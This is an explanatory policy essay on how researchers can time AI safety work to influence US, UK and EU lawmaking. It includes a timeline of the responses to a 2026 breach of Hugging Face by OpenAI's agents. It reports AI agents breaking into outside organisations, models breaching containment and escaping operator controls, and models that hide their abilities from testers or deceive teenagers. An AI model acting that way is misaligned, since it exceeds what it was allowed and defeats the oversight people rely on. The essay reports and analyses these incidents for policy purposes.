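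In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have put a three-year freeze on state laws governing how companies build AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft also required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months. For a team that had counted auditors for California or Illinois, the draft could have blocked the state audit rules, but it could also have given the count a new use, because Obernolte and Trahan would have needed to know whether enough auditors existed for two audits a year.

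The elections of 3 November 2026 made a broad federal override of state laws much less likely. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan was reportedly reworking the FRONTIER Act, another bill she had written with Obernolte, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The new version would also add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Few people have tried to define what an auditor would check in such a case, so the question suits a team that can start now.

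Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Trump's order and the litigation task force also remain in place. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore predicts that Congress will hold hearings and demand documents early in 2027, but that most broad bills will fail before the 2028 election cycle. It gives bipartisan measures such as children's online safety and chip export controls the best odds.

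In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Anton Leicht (2026) predicted deadlock until the midterms, then a brief window in which few legislators would be content to do nothing. He expected it to close around late 2027, when presidential candidates began campaigning. The deadlock came as he predicted. He also assumed that majorities would be narrow and that AI would not be decisive in the election, but the Democrats won comfortably, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll is only weak evidence against his assumption about AI, because people are not always reliable about why they voted the way they did.

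Leicht warned that a law passed because everyone wants to do something may be a poor one. He advised safety advocates to connect their proposals to subjects the public already cares about, since negotiators tend to throw out anything that stands alone. For example, a child safety bill could require tests for deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as age checks. A study of how often chatbots deceive teenagers could then inform both a child safety bill and a frontier AI bill. However, researchers who follow this advice may drift towards whatever polls well, and some serious risks, such as AI systems that hide their abilities from testers, have no obvious link to a popular subject.

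### Britain's missing bill

In the King's Speech of July 2024, Britain's new Labour government promised to work towards legislation on the developers of the most powerful AI models. The UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 still listed no such bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks...* (September 2026). In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers could not agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover.

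The delay would have hurt a team that built a study around one clause of the promised bill, because there was never a clause to study. British researchers had better prospects with questions that any version of the bill would raise, such as which incidents companies should report.

Reporting came up instead in a different bill. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a speech at Imperial College London titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that he planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, to deal with AI systems that escape control. The changes would cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses.

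His critics doubted much would follow. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that he had offered "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She thought reporting duties might fall only on the victims of incidents, such as operators of essential services. But on 24 October, Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government had tabled a clause the previous week to regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. By her account, ministers would have broad discretion to inspect the companies and test their products.

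The cyber bill had reached the House of Lords by then, so researchers had much less time to influence it than a new bill would have allowed. A researcher following only the promised AI bill could easily have missed the clause. It helps to search every bill before a legislature for the research topic (incident reporting, audits, security of model weights), because a relevant bill may not have "AI" in its title.

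The British plans kept changing. Around the start of December, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. He asked the AI Security Institute to publish its letter briefing him on growing risks, and the institute will propose international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Outsiders can read the letter to learn what evidence he has already received.

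The Trump administration had for a time blocked testing bodies outside the US, including the institute, from examining American companies' newest models. Narayan announced in his speech that the institute had resumed testing them. A study that needs access to an unreleased model should have a substitute, such as an open-weight model the team has already tested by the same method.

### The breach of Hugging Face

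OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The table counts days from the disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | Days after disclosure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | 14 | Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations |
| 26 August | 41 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports |
| 5 to 11 September | 51 to 57 | Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI |
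| 29 September | 75 | Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House |
| 12 October | 88 | Narayan promised amendments to the British cyber bill |
| 16 October | 92 | NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices |
| 1 December | 138 | Congress had still passed no frontier safety law |

The dates of the reports come from Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026), the date of the inquiry from Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026), and the date of the accord from the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

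For the first six weeks, nearly all the direct evidence came from the companies involved. Hugging Face had its own security records, and OpenAI had records of its agents' actions. METR and Redwood, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control, could check OpenAI's account, but they must have relied heavily on OpenAI's material to study the agents' reasoning. Senators had independent reports about two weeks before the inquiry opened. An academic team without access to OpenAI's material could add little about the breach itself.

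Such a team could still have helped with the rules proposed in response. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, set out the company's preferences on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. One was a duty to give prompt written notice to affected parties when a model bypasses another organisation's security without permission and "materially" accesses, alters or destroys its systems or data. A team with a log of past incidents could have counted within days how many that wording would cover and how many it would miss, such as attempts that a company stopped in time.

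NIST had the most useful preparation. It had held its workshop on AI incidents in May, two months before the breach, and its staff had experience running secure tests on advanced models. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the resulting ten voluntary practices, which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They cover how to prepare for, detect, respond to, recover from and report cases in which agents act against their operators' controls during training or testing.

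Members of a task group in NIST's AI consortium, which is made up of outside organisations that work with the agency, gave feedback on the practices. ExecutiveGov mentions no public comment round, so a researcher outside the consortium who was waiting for a Federal Register notice may have had no chance to comment. MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans a "community of interest" on AI incidents, which would inform future publications. Joining such a group takes little time and may let members see a text that is never released for public comment.

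A team that started from nothing on 16 July could have finished a small document comparison by the end of the month. An evaluation that took 56 days, the median age of the preprints in Iacono's sample, would have appeared on 10 September, too late for the three August reports but 19 days before the White House accord. A five-month expert survey would finish in mid-December, shortly before the new Congress meets. A new laboratory trial would take more than a year and finish in the second half of 2027, about when Leicht expects campaigning to close the window.

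Slow research can therefore still be useful after a sudden event. Only finished work could reach companies and ministers while they were making promises in the first three months, but legislators may spend much of 2027 deciding which of those promises to turn into law. Before abandoning the subject, a team that misses the first phase should ask what those legislators will need.

### Planning for dates that move

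Spreading work across jurisdictions protects a team best when the same event can't close all of its windows. Suppose each of three state bills has an 80% chance of becoming law, and there is a 50% chance that Congress then overrides all such laws. A finding that all three states could use has this chance of informing at least one law that survives:

three states = 0.5 × (1 − 0.2³) ≈ 50%

If the team replaces one state with a British bill that has a 40% chance, and nothing in Washington affects it, the result is:

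two states and Britain = 1 − 0.6 × [1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.2²)] ≈ 69%

The British bill is no more likely to survive than any single state's law, since 0.8 × 0.5 is also 40%. It helps because a federal override would not affect it. If the chance of an override falls to 10%, which the midterms may have made more realistic, the figures become 89% and 92%, and the British work may not justify the effort of learning another country's procedures. These numbers are invented. A short-staffed team may also do better to serve one jurisdiction well.

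A team responding to a government consultation should put its methods, data and findings in full in a report that makes sense to someone who has never heard of the consultation. The submission can then be a short letter that applies the findings to the numbered questions. If the government cancels the consultation, only the letter is wasted. The team should publish the report before it submits the letter, so that officials elsewhere can cite the report whatever happens to the consultation.

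A team also needs a set date for deciding whether to continue. Staff who have prepared for a bill for two years will usually want to wait another six months, so it is better to write down the test for continuing at the start. For the British bill, a team might have decided in July 2024 to check every six months whether the government had published a text, named an official in charge or set a date for introducing the bill. If it found none of these at two checks in a row, it would move its evidence to another bill or country.

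The preparation costs from the earlier invented trial show why continuing can be reasonable and why it can also be a trap. Preparation cost 2 units at the start and 0.1 units a month, and its expected gain was 10q, where q is the chance that officials ask the question in time. After 26 months the team has spent 4.6 units, but that money is gone whatever it decides. To wait another 12 months, it has to spend only 1.2 units more:

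continue if 10q > 1.2, or q > 12%

But if the same people could earn 3 units on another project during those months, that loss counts as well:

continue if 10q > 1.2 + 3, or q > 42%

When a bill looks unlikely, it is still worth maintaining a dataset that needs a few hours' work each month, but not keeping a laboratory team idle. Redirecting the work is often better than dropping it, because a protocol written for one country's bill may need only small changes to suit another's.

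A team needs people who are free to handle urgent requests. Suppose a team of six expects three such requests a year, each taking two people three weeks. That is 18 of the team's roughly 276 person-weeks, or about 7% of its time. Because these weeks can't be scheduled, two people should always be on work they can interrupt without harm, such as updating a dataset. They should not be the only ones running sessions with trial participants. The team should also agree in advance who may approve a quick memo, because waiting a week for an employer's approval would use up a third of the three weeks.

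The team should also know who will read the memo. In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, intended as a rapid-response body for when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. Lau and colleagues write that it will draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. That list doesn't include university researchers, so any who want the caucus to call them should introduce themselves before the next incident. House Democrats have also asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. If the companies agree, committee staff will receive raw accounts long before any researcher does, and will probably need help interpreting them.

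### Do events reward the loudest voice?

A critic could say that chasing events gives influence to whoever reacts first and most forcefully, and the events of 2026 support this criticism well. OpenAI's agents caused the breach, OpenAI held most of the evidence, and eight weeks after the disclosure the company was telling Congress what the law should contain. Lehane wrote that the policy window was open and that OpenAI intended to use it. He wanted duties only for a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", along with protection for open models that do not compete at the frontier.

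OpenAI also endorsed four California bills that day, covering independent assessors, AI auditors, chatbots used by children and the screening of gene-synthesis orders. It had not supported some of them before, and Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsements could help persuade the governor to sign but could not change the wording. Supporters of stronger rules might welcome the endorsements, since a company that accepts audits makes audit requirements easier to pass. But a legislator who hears mainly from one company may not learn which duties the company left out.

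An event can also distort research. One dramatic breach shows that a kind of failure is possible but reveals almost nothing about how often it happens or whether it is the worst risk. If every team switches to studying agents that break into computer systems, fewer people will be studying biological misuse or hidden deception when policymakers next make decisions on those subjects. Advocates may overstate what the event proved and lose credibility, as Leicht thinks they did over biological risk in the first wave of AI policy.

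The critic's case is weaker for the more technical texts. NIST's practices drew on existing cybersecurity guides and a workshop held before the breach, and Britain's cyber clause went into a bill that officials were already preparing for other reasons. Loud voices probably matter more in the first weeks, when politicians are choosing what to say, than later, when officials write definitions. If careful researchers stay out of those first weeks on principle, politicians will hear only from companies and campaigners.

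A team can avoid chasing headlines by responding only to events that raise a question already on its list. A group that had been counting AI incidents for a year had good reason to write to Senator Hawley in September, but a group that normally studies bias in hiring did not, however much attention the subject was getting. The team should state in its memo how many incidents similar to the one in the news are on record, and send the memo to the company concerned as well as to its critics.

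## Later entry points after a rule is adopted

A researcher who misses every deadline before lawmakers adopt a rule can often still affect how it works. Most AI laws and codes let somebody revise part of the text or decide what it requires in practice. The EU AI Act gives researchers unusually many ways to influence these decisions.

| Route | Who can start it | Evidence it calls for | When |
|---|---|---|---|
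| Delegated act on the compute threshold (Article 51) | The Commission | How algorithms, hardware and the strongest models have changed | "When necessary" |
| Review clause (Article 112) | The Commission | Gaps in the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and how well the Act works | Yearly for the lists, with wider reports due in August 2028 and August 2029 |
| Alert about a model (Article 90) | The scientific panel | Facts about one model | At any time |
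| Enforcement (Articles 91 and 92) | The Commission, sometimes prompted by a complaint or the panel | Signs that a provider is not meeting its duties | At any time since 2 August 2026 |
| Update of the Code of Practice (Article 56) | The AI Office | New technology, new risks and experience with the rules | A review at least every two years |
| Guidelines | The Commission | Cases that the current guidelines handle badly | No fixed date |
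| Technical standards | The Commission requests them and European standards bodies write them | Methods that other people can repeat | August 2027 or later for general-purpose models |

Outsiders can lodge a complaint themselves, but to use the other routes they have to persuade one of the bodies in the second column. A finding that suits one route may be useless for another. A study of 30 models could help the Commission choose a new threshold, but an alert needs evidence about a single model.

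### The compute threshold as a test case

A general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Researchers have no agreed way to measure this directly, so Article 51 presumes that a model has these capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

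Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold in light of developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". It must do so "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art", but the article sets no date and no test for when a change is necessary.

The natural target was 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The Commission usually takes feedback on a draft delegated act for four weeks. After it adopts the act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months.

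latest draft, normal case = 2 August 2026 − 3 months − 28 days = 4 April 2026

latest draft, extended case = 2 August 2026 − 6 months − 28 days = 5 January 2026

Neither date leaves the Commission any time to read the feedback, so the effective deadline for evidence was earlier still, probably in late 2025.

In early October 2025 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research arm, published six studies of how the EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists their subjects as compute thresholds, how to categorise models, what safety benchmarks can contribute to judging systemic risk, whether a model's reach should count, how to account for changes in a model's behaviour, and how to identify high-impact capabilities. Outside specialists wrote the study on compute thresholds,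 *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which carries a notice that its contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

The subject then reached the Commission's agenda. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from early February that ranked the measures needed to implement the Act. Procedural rules for enforcement ranked first, and a review of the compute threshold was also among the priorities. The Commission set aside the criteria for systemic risk, energy reporting and codes of practice, although it was unclear whether that ruled them out for the whole year.

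On 9 April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the coming months. The deadline for a new threshold to apply by August under the normal timetable had passed five days before the article appeared. A new threshold could still have applied by then, but only if Parliament and the Council had both promised early not to object.

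The EU AI Act's compute threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in a version dated 3 September 2026, after lawmakers had amended many other parts of the law. As of early December, the Commission does not seem to have published a draft that would change the threshold.

### Why timely evidence changed nothing

In the value-of-information expression, c, the chance that a finding changes the decision, must have been low in this case, because p and r were both high. Lateness does not explain the failure, and neither does obscurity, since the Commission's own research arm published the studies. Outsiders can only infer why c was low.

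One likely reason is that people can agree that a number is old without agreeing which way to move it. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computation to reach a given capability, and that the largest training runs grow fourfold. Both rates are assumptions. Lawmakers agreed on the threshold in December 2023, so after three years:

threshold that tracks a fixed level of capability = 10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

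threshold that tracks the largest training runs = 10^25 × 4^3 = 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP

The second figure is about 1,700 times the first, and the Act partly supports both. Article 51(3) mentions algorithmic improvements, which make smaller training runs more capable and so point to a lower threshold. But the definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which points to a higher one. Anyone who argues for an update therefore has to say whether the law should cover every model at least as capable as the best models of 2023 or only the best models of today.

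Limited staffing is a reason to raise the threshold. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began. Prović had counted about 33 models above the threshold in 2025, so the unit had roughly one person per model, and Bertuzzi expected more models. But if the Commission raised the threshold, it would need another way to identify dangerous models below it. The systemic-risk criteria are meant to do this, but the Commission set them aside in February, which may have made it harder to finish revising the threshold.

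Officials could also reasonably have thought the change was not urgent. Providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can classify smaller models individually, so a badly set threshold does less harm than it would in a law with no exceptions. Companies had spent a year preparing for the 10^25 threshold, and Bertuzzi notes the tension between keeping the rule current and keeping it predictable. Raising the threshold just before enforcement might also have looked like a concession to American companies while the Trump administration was attacking the EU's digital rules.

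None of these reasons is a complete defence. Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to act when "necessary", but the Commission decides when that is, so it can postpone the decision indefinitely without missing a deadline. A review clause with a date would at least have forced officials to publish a conclusion.

A team that wants to reopen the question now could present a choice between three thresholds: 10^25, 10^26 and one number in between. For each, it could list the companies covered, the models below the threshold that match those above it on tests of dangerous skills, and the staff needed for supervision. It could then take the comparison to a member of the European Parliament, who can put a written question to the Commission, or to a national government, which can raise the matter at the AI Board. The Board's next meeting is expected in early March 2027.

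#### Changing how people count

A fixed threshold can still cover different models if officials change how they count computation. The European Commission (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models include an annex on training compute and a section on reviewing and updating the guidelines.

Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for its main training run and another 2 × 10^24 to generate synthetic training data. If both count, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the model is presumed to carry systemic risk. If only the main run counts, the model is below the threshold. The Commission can revise guidelines without giving Parliament or the Council a chance to object, so a finding about how developers use computation may lead to a change sooner through guidelines than through a delegated act. But guidelines only explain how the Commission reads the law, and a court could read it differently.

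### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Act also lets independent experts formally warn the Commission. Under Article 90, the scientific panel can issue a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must name the provider's point of contact, describe the facts and give reasons.

If the panel thinks a model below the threshold belongs in the systemic-risk category, it can draw on criteria in an annex to the Act, including the model's training computation, benchmark results, autonomy and reach. A model is presumed to have high reach when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. A team that finds unexpectedly strong hacking skills in a small model could save the panel some work by organising its results under these headings.

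No panel existed to receive such evidence until the Commission appointed its members in June 2026, ten months after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October and then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests about recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. It does not seem to have issued an alert yet.

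On 23 November the panel began scoping its first projects, which cover evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The AI Office also invited members to suggest topics. This stage is equivalent to NIST's requests for information before drafting. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës as its vice-chair, so researchers can see whom to approach.

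The Act's Advisory Forum represents commercial and non-commercial interests. Uuk reports that in November its members were considering AI companions and AI agents as subjects for future advice. Researchers who study how agents fail may find the forum easier to reach than the panel, although the forum cannot issue alerts.

After an alert, the Commission must inform the AI Board, but it may then investigate, demand documents or do nothing, so this route has some of the same weakness as Article 51(3). An alert about one named model would still be harder to put off than a general study, because the Commission would have to explain the delay if that model later caused harm.

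### Evidence for enforcement

The first enforcement cases help settle what a rule requires, though they cannot change its wording. For example, the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and companies will learn what counts as adequate partly from what the AI Office accepts.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's legal summary, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, gives the date as 29 August. Unlike NIST, the AI Office sends its requests to companies and can seek fines for misleading answers.

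Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. If a company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

External evaluation was among the experts' favourite measures, but the drafters of the Code narrowed it. Even so, it was one of the first subjects the AI Office asked about. A researcher who lost the argument over the text in 2025 could therefore return to the subject in 2026 with a more practical finding, such as how much access an outside tester needs to produce a meaningful result.

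In more specific follow-up questions, the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. Uuk reports that the office also wants to know about claims that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A team that has measured this in older and newer models could send its results now, while officials are reading the companies' replies.

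According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers (companies that build products on someone else's model). It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser. A complaint needs narrower evidence than a consultation response. It should identify the company, the duty at issue, the date and the facts, for example that a provider's published test result cannot be reproduced using the method the provider describes.

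Some researchers could help without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In a recent open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argued that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. A tested method for estimating a model's training computation from outside the company would serve that purpose and help the Commission apply its threshold.

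Campaigners think the early months matter most. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped organise an appeal for active enforcement, said that the first three to six months "are likely to set the tone for years". By that estimate, the formative period ends between 2 November 2026 and 2 February 2027. SaferAI wanted its message on the record before the first decisions, so she had reason to stress urgency. She is probably right that first cases create expectations, but a regulator can also become stricter after a failure.

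Drafts of the procedural rules for these cases are also open to comment. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) responded to one such draft. The time limits and access rights in these rules can determine whether outside experts see the evidence, but few safety researchers would think to read a regulation on procedure.

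### Interpreting and updating the Code

The Code of Practice has its own review timetable. Article 56(8) directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the Code's review and adaptation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the office will review the Code at least every two years and may also facilitate an update in response to new technology, changes in the risks or experience with the rules.

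The two-year period, counted from the Code's publication, ends on 10 July 2027. The first edition took 238 days from first draft to final text. If an update took as long and had to be ready by that date, its first draft would have been due on 14 November 2026. The review could well begin later or show that no update is needed, and the office has said it may propose a streamlined process. A shorter process would probably have fewer comment windows, which would favor evidence that is already public when the review starts.

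Signatories would also have to accept any updated version, which the office will invite them to sign, and they can withdraw at any time. Drafters will therefore face the same pressure as in 2025 to avoid wording that leading developers might reject, and evidence of what companies already do will again be useful.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups, has published a list of subjects for future reviews. It wants more guidance on identifying systemic risks and more detail on external evaluations. It also notes that research on evaluations, benchmarks and monitoring after release is still developing. A team starting a five-month survey in December 2026 could have results on one of these subjects in May 2027, before the two years are up but possibly after drafting has begun.

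#### Meetings that settle the details

Between reviews, companies and officials discuss how to interpret the existing text. The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The European Commission publishes the taskforce's rules of procedure and member list. In its 2026 meetings, the taskforce discussed manipulation, monitoring after release, and aggregate forecasts, which providers may use to estimate how soon their models will reach a new level of risk.

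The German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* presents the fourth meeting, on 17 July, as tightening obligations, so that providers must monitor how people use a model as well as test it before release. But CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* says the AI Office presented how analysing usage can support monitoring and risk assessment. The second reading is safer, because a presentation to signatories does not amend the Code.

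Participants at the same meeting also discussed marginal-risk clauses, which would let a developer release a riskier model on the grounds that competitors already offer comparably unsafe ones. According to the German article, the AI Office said that developers could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. The office had not yet settled on a method for deciding whether a competitor's model is as unsafe as the developer claims. Researchers could help the office develop one, starting by running the same dangerous-capability tests on the new model and on the rival model its developer cites.

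Researchers do not sit on the Taskforce, but they can follow its discussions with a short delay and write to the AI Office before a subject comes up again. The office published its report of the July meeting on 3 August, 17 days later.

Research can also affect how companies interpret a single commitment. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how to interpret Commitment 8 and what providers should do first. The commitment covers who at a provider is responsible for managing systemic risk. The study concentrates on Measure 8.1, which requires a provider to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works.

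The study first analyses each measure's wording, its purpose and the surrounding law. It then compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and finally uses the results to set priorities and write a detailed checklist. This needs no experiment or access to a model, so it is much quicker than a trial. A checklist published by the Commission is not binding, but a company's compliance staff may well use it rather than work out the answer themselves.

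Some of the law's key phrases change in meaning as research advances. The Act requires state-of-the-art evaluations, for example, and officials do not have to amend it when a better protocol appears. Researchers in Oxford published work on the state of the art in April 2026. A team with a new evaluation method could help raise the standard by showing that other laboratories can run it at a reasonable cost.

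#### Standards

The Code is meant as a stopgap until European standards exist, which Farrell and Emborg, in *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, expect in August 2027 or later. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty, so the standard's wording matters almost as much as the law's.

European standards bodies work through committees of national delegates. Researchers usually join through their national standards organisation and may have to attend meetings for years. Large companies can pay staff to do this, while most universities give no credit for it. But committees need exact test procedures, which researchers are often better placed to supply than lobbyists. The procedures need to give the same result in different laboratories, which matters more to a committee than whether the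 findings are striking.

### What the Digital Omnibus reopened

The EU also changed the Act itself in 2026. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit and policing, or as safety components of products. This category is separate from systemic risk, which concerns the most capable general-purpose models. Most duties for systems in sensitive areas were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for safety components of regulated products a year later.

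The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those dates. According to Mondaq (2026), it delays the duties for sensitive uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for safety components of regulated products by one year, to 2 August 2028.

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), lawmakers said they postponed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both late. They set fixed dates instead of linking the duties to the publication of standards, and Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on another extension. Research teams should not plan on one either, even though the EU has already moved these dates once.

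The postponement left several texts unfinished, and the Omnibus added new ones.

| Opening | Date | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Template for assessing effects on fundamental rights | Feedback closes on 15 January 2027 | A trial of the draft with organisations that use such systems |
| Delegated acts on overlaps with product-safety law | Due by 2 August 2027 | A comparison of the protection that each set of rules gives |
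| Duties for sensitive uses | Apply from 2 December 2027 | Tests of whether human overseers notice errors, and a record of practice before the duties apply |
| Delegated acts on AI in machinery | Due by 2 August 2028 | Accident data and tests of safety components |

The overlap rules illustrate how soon a distant date can become urgent. Some products already have to meet strict safety laws, and the Commission must specify where those laws protect people well enough to limit the AI Act's duties. Suppose it allows four weeks to revise the text after four weeks of feedback, and six weeks to write the draft:

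latest draft = 2 August 2027 − 56 days = 7 June 2027

effective deadline = 7 June 2027 − 42 days = 26 April 2027

A five-month study started on 1 December 2026 would finish around 1 May, a few days too late to influence the draft's structure but early enough for the feedback period.

Guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also unfinished. The Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act: Commission Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-risk AI Systems* noted that it was still subject to consultation and possible revision. The draft relies heavily on examples, such as whether software that writes job descriptions is exempt. A researcher could test some of these examples by checking whether recruiters almost always follow suggestions that an AI system's provider describes as preparatory. If they do, the system is making the decision in practice.

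The delay gave researchers more time. A team starting in December 2026 has a year before the duties for sensitive uses apply, which is long enough to run a substantial trial of human oversight.

The delay also hinders research, because nobody can study how the duties work until they apply. Under Article 112, as adopted in 2024, the Commission must report by 2 August 2028 on whether to extend the list of high-risk areas and how well supervision works. If that date still stands, the report will be due eight months after the duties for sensitive uses begin and on the day the duties for products begin. Officials will have little experience with the duties by then, so independent studies from the first half of 2028 could matter more than usual. A broader evaluation of the Act is due a year later.

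### Updates built into US state laws

Some state frontier AI laws require regular reviews. Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology must assess recent evidence by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, and recommend whether to change the definitions that decide which models and developers the law covers. The test of how many models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP match those trained with more would directly inform that recommendation. A team that missed the 2025 bill can send its results each autumn, in time for the department's report and for sponsors preparing bills for January.

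California set a date for advice on its definitions, but only the Legislature can change them. The European Commission can change its threshold itself but has no deadline for deciding whether to. California's arrangement is easier to plan around, though the Commission's would be faster if officials chose to use it. A law could combine the two by requiring an agency to decide by a fixed date each year and to publish its reasons if it leaves the threshold unchanged.

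SB 53 also requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, along with the reasons for it, within 30 days. Companies can therefore adopt a better test or safeguard without waiting for legislators, and outsiders can see whether they did. A researcher could send a finding to the staff responsible for a company's framework a few months before the anniversary of its last revision.

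New York's RAISE Act creates an office in the state's financial regulator that will publish annual reports, and Illinois will have independent audits every year from 2028. Each cycle gives researchers another date to work towards. The early reports may be thin, because companies are still learning what to disclose and the officials reading them are new to the work. A team that compares the first reports from California, New York and Illinois could show which questions produced useful answers, and sponsors in all three states could use those findings when they next amend their laws.
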